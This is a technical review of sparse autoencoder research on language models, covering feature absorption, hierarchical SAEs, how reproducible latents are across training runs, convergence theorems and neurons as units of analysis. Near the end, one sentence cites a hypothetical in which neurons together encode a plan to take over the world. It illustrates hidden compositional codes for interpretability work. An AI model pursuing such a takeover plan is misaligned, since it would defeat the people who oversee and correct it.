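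Matryoshka SAEs were tested on a tree of 20 planted features in 20 dimensions, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. An ordinary SAE absorbed the parent features, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered nearly the correct directions and kept the parent latents active. This is good evidence that nesting can prevent absorption. The data did not include two independent properties that combine freely, such as colour and shape.

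In larger tests, the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs depended on the data. They recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, where features are hierarchical and correlated. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, where features are independent, they recovered only 7–9% of the features, about the same as BatchTopK and JumpReLU, while TopK recovered 43%. Matryoshka SAEs also had no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers can compare latents with known properties of the board.

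Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each latent can have a parent, and a child's activation counts only if its parent is active:

$$f_i^*(\mathbf{x}) = f_i(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{parent}(i)}^*(\mathbf{x}) > 0\big]$$

The loss also requires each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the input. This prevents absorption, in which a parent switches off when its child fires. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents had slightly more composition than Matryoshka SAEs and much less than TopK SAEs. With about 6,000 latents, they had less than Matryoshka SAEs. Cao and colleagues did not test Tree SAEs on planted features.

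A tree also suits nested categories better than combinations of attributes. "Dog" fits under "animal", but "blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square", and a Tree SAE allows each latent only one parent. If the parent were "blue", the "blue square" and "blue circle" latents would still have to encode the shapes.

Matching-pursuit SAEs instead choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier toy experiment in which this method learned a hierarchy with correlated features that Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct. But in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, these SAEs reconstructed the data best while recovering the planted features poorly. When the features overlapped more, reconstruction improved and recovery got worse, which suggests that the SAEs were exploiting accidental overlaps. On GPT-2 small,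 their latents were also more composed than those of ordinary TopK SAEs.

Chanin and Till's tied SAE is still the clearest success at separating independent features. However, their test had only four features, and tied SAEs with too few latents mixed features.

Korznikov et al. and Levinson tested their penalties on language models, where nobody knows the correct features. A more direct test would be to train an SAE on data with planted colour and shape features, with enough latents for every pairing. OrtSAE's penalty should help if all the planted directions are perpendicular. Separate colour and shape latents would then incur no penalty, while latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and so be penalised.

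## Is any dictionary the canonical one?

Each of these training methods produces a different dictionary for the same activations. A canonical set of latents has to be complete, atomic and unique. Stitching showed that small dictionaries are incomplete, and meta-SAEs gave some evidence that the latents of a large one are not atomic. Uniqueness is easier to test, because researchers can train two SAEs of the same kind and count the latents that appear in both.

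### Same data, different starting weights

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a match in the other SAE with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found far less agreement. They trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP (a block of neurons within a layer) of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

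Only 42% of latents passed, though an earlier EleutherAI post on the same experiment gave 53%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

A third study helps explain the gap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared.

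| Study | Model and site | SAE | Rule for a match | Latents matched in another SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream, layer 8 | ReLU with L1 penalty | Decoder | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | TopK, 16,384 latents | Decoder | 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP, layer 6 | TopK, 32,768 latents | Encoder and decoder, same partner | 42% |
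| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, one MLP | About 131,000 latents | Encoder and decoder, same partner | 30% |

The difference between the first two rows probably comes mostly from the SAE design. Gerasimov and colleagues held the model, layer and width fixed and found that 81% of the latents in an L1 SAE returned in at least 95% of the other runs, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with a similar L0. The L1 SAE also explained less of the variance (83% against 89%), but that does not fully account for the difference in stability. When an L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 and a TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 explained almost the same amount of variance (about 86%), 76% of the L1 SAE's latents were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's.

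The second and third rows differ in model, site and width, among other things. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as SAEs got wider and as more latents were active, and rose with longer training. The pairing method matters little, since both groups got nearly the same result with one-to-one pairing as with a search for the nearest latent. The additional requirement on the encoder may lower the figure somewhat.

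The amount of training data can't explain why Leask and colleagues found more agreement, because their SAEs were trained on only 300 million tokens. It did matter in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. Only 2% of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close.

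Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about TopK. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents from TopK SAEs for language models. A large minority of latents could still be unmatched. For example, if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would also be 0.80. In synthetic data with 16 planted features, their TopK SAE recovered the features much better than a standard SAE did, with an average similarity of 0.97 compared with 0.63. But the TopK SAE had exactly the right width and number of active latents, and nobody knows the right values for a language model.

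### What the unmatched latents represent

Latents that appear in only one SAE can still be easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found one that responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other SAE was only 0.10. Anyone who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents.

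Unstable latents seem to matter less to the model than stable ones. In the GPT-2 SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off up to four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. This still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable latents. Longer training did not remove the unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8% of the dictionary after 10 billion tokens.

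Individual unstable latents rarely reappear across runs, but the space they jointly span does. Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic test to show how this can happen. They planted 80 features with directions spread across 32 dimensions and another 20 with directions in a single plane. SAEs found the first 80 in nearly every run. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs produced different directions within the same plane.

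A search for atomic units can't rely on geometry alone to separate simple directions from composed ones, because every direction in a plane is a weighted sum of two others.

A latent can also be reproducible without being atomic. If a "blue square" latent gives the lowest loss, good training should find it every time. The L1 penalty favours such latents, and SAEs with that penalty are also the most stable. The descriptions of stable latents also suggest that they aren't atomic: 32% contain the word "phrase", compared with 4% for unstable latents, whose descriptions more often mention fragments of words.

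A "blue square" latent has a similarity of 0.71 with a "blue" latent, just enough to count as a match under the usual threshold, so a composed dictionary could appear to match an atomic one.

### The hope that wider SAEs converge

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. Clarke and colleagues also see grounds for optimism because latents co-occur less in wider SAEs, although new combinations could also reduce co-occurrence. Peng and colleagues give the most developed case for convergence.

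They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ atoms from a list of $M$. They prove that, if the data are varied enough, any other exact dictionary must sometimes use at least $K$ entries, and one with fewer than $M$ entries must sometimes use at least $2K$. They illustrate the advantage of atoms with a tree next to a pavement. A single word for the pair is efficient until someone has to describe the tree alone, which takes a second word to cancel the pavement.

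"Varied enough" is a strong condition because it requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together, with strengths that vary freely. Coloured shapes don't meet it if each shape has only one colour, because "blue" and "red" never occur together. If "blue" and "square" also always have equal strengths, nine composed latents describe every input exactly with one active latent instead of two. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where we most expect composition.

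A second theorem covers SAEs with fewer latents than there are atoms. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and $p_{(j)}$ is the share for the $j$-th most common atom, a good dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

for some constant $C$. In words, an atom must be common compared with all the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. The guarantee grows slowly. If frequencies fall with rank to the power 1.5, eight times as many latents only double the number of atoms that the theorem guarantees. SAEs in the researchers' simulations did much better than that. The theorem also requires the right limit on active latents, and it does not cover SAEs with more latents than atoms, where there is spare room for combinations.

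Their experiments on embedding models support part of the theory. About 70% of a narrow SAE's latents persisted, but this figure came from matching directions, again with a threshold of 0.7, so a "blue" latent could have been matched to a "blue square" one. Comparing activations makes this mistake less likely. If three colours and three shapes are equally common and combine freely, the activations of a "blue" latent and a "blue square" latent have a correlation of only 0.5. By this measure, 60% of latents persisted in one model and 66% in the other, so most of the direction matches are probably not between pairs like "blue" and "blue square".

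SAEs trained on different texts also had between 26% and 59% of their directions in common. For principal components, which depend heavily on the data, the median overlap was 1%. These results suggest that SAEs consistently find some of the same directions, but that these shared directions are far from a complete list.

Even under this theory, directions are not always unique. If "dog" always comes with "animal", an SAE can subtract some of the animal direction from its "dog" latent and make its "animal" latent fire more strongly on dogs. Both latents still fire on the same inputs, and their contributions still add up to the same vector. We could then identify the two latents by when they fire, but a decomposition of their directions would depend on which "dog" direction the SAE had learned.

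One experiment suggests that something other than width may cause splitting. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the general latent for words starting with "a" no longer got worse at medium widths. The wider GPT-2 SAEs used for stitching all had nearly the same number of active latents (L0), so we can't tell from those comparisons whether wide SAEs would still learn composed latents at a higher L0.

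### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary widths and keeping the one that works best for the task.

They tested this with their GPT-2 SAEs. In the first test, a classifier predicted a label, such as a review's sentiment or a text's language, from a single latent. Accuracy showed no consistent trend as SAE width increased, and how it changed differed across the eight datasets.

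The second test was about removing concepts. The researchers trained a linear probe for each class in a dataset, removed up to 50 latents relevant to one class, and checked whether only that class's probe got worse. They describe their score as a measure of how well the removal isolates one class. On two datasets, the score generally fell with SAE width, though not steadily, so wider SAEs seem to do worse. However, their printed formula subtracts the other probes' accuracy from the target probe's accuracy after the removal. A successful removal would lower that number, so under the formula, wider SAEs would seem to do better.

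If a wide SAE spreads a concept over hundreds of latents, removing 50 of them will leave much of the concept in place. That would make a narrow SAE more convenient for this task, but would not show that its latents are simpler. Similarly, a "blue square" latent would be the best single predictor of a "blue square" label even though it is composed.

In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored close to those trained on 500 million on single-latent classification and concept removal, even though few latents matched. This supports choosing an SAE on practical grounds, since many dictionaries can do the same job. But good task performance doesn't show which dictionary, if any, contains the model's own units.

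### Are there discrete units to find?

In a 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis, Lewis Smith questions an assumption behind the search for a canonical dictionary: that a model is built from discrete features. Paulo and Belrose cite Smith for the point that anyone hoping to list all of a model's features assumes there is a single objective decomposition. They regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activation space and expect that its categories can be divided further.

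The evidence on curved features and shared planes partly supports this doubt, because no particular set of directions stands out in those cases. But the doubt does not apply equally to the whole dictionary, because many latents reappear in nearly every run. An account without discrete features would have to explain why they do.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 essay, raises a different problem, which is that activations alone cannot reveal the units a model uses. Suppose one model's later layers respond to blue and to square separately, while another's respond only to blue squares. If the two models have identical activations at an earlier layer, an SAE trained there receives the same data from both. Changing the SAE's loss could not reveal which description matches the computation, so researchers would have to examine the later layers or intervene.

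SAE latents can still reflect what a model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. Stability is therefore better evidence of learned structure than a convincing label, even if the later layers divide that structure differently.

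The answer also depends on what it means for one concept to be part of another. Bussmann and colleagues discussed two views, and only the first leaves room for canonical units. The first is the containment view, on which "Einstein" literally includes "scientist". The second is that concepts are linked only by inference, in which case it may be arbitrary which ones a dictionary treats as basic.

### Back to neurons

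A model's neurons avoid some of these problems. The model's weights determine its neurons, so a researcher does not have to choose a width, a sparsity penalty or a random seed. Neurons are also complete in a limited sense, because an MLP's output is exactly a weighted sum of its neurons' activations plus a constant. But most of the SAEs discussed here were trained on the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own and also carries the outputs of attention layers.

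The old objection to neurons is that many seem to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata disputes this and attributes much of the apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related meanings as it develops. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi cautions against comparing the 1.7% directly with Cammarata's estimate of 90% for Qwen3-32B. The models and tools both differ. Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary.

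In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to trace how a model produces its outputs. This weakens one practical reason for training an SAE, which is to get a sparser basis than neurons provide.

A neuron that mainly represents one idea is monosemantic, but it isn't necessarily atomic. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out better than an expensive one. This is a single recognisable idea, but it has obvious parts, including a feeling, a price and a comparison. thezvi likens such neurons to German compound words.

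The same applies to the November 2026 study by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, who found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Science and Germany are related through Einstein, so a neuron could combine them without counting as a case of unrelated concepts. These findings make neurons more credible as units of analysis, but they are not evidence about whether SAE latents are atomic or composed.

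Neurons can also form a compositional code. Neel Nanda worries that people could understand each neuron and still miss what several do together. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. Researchers could train a meta-SAE on the neurons' output directions and compare the result with the result for SAE latents to see whether neurons also have shared parts.
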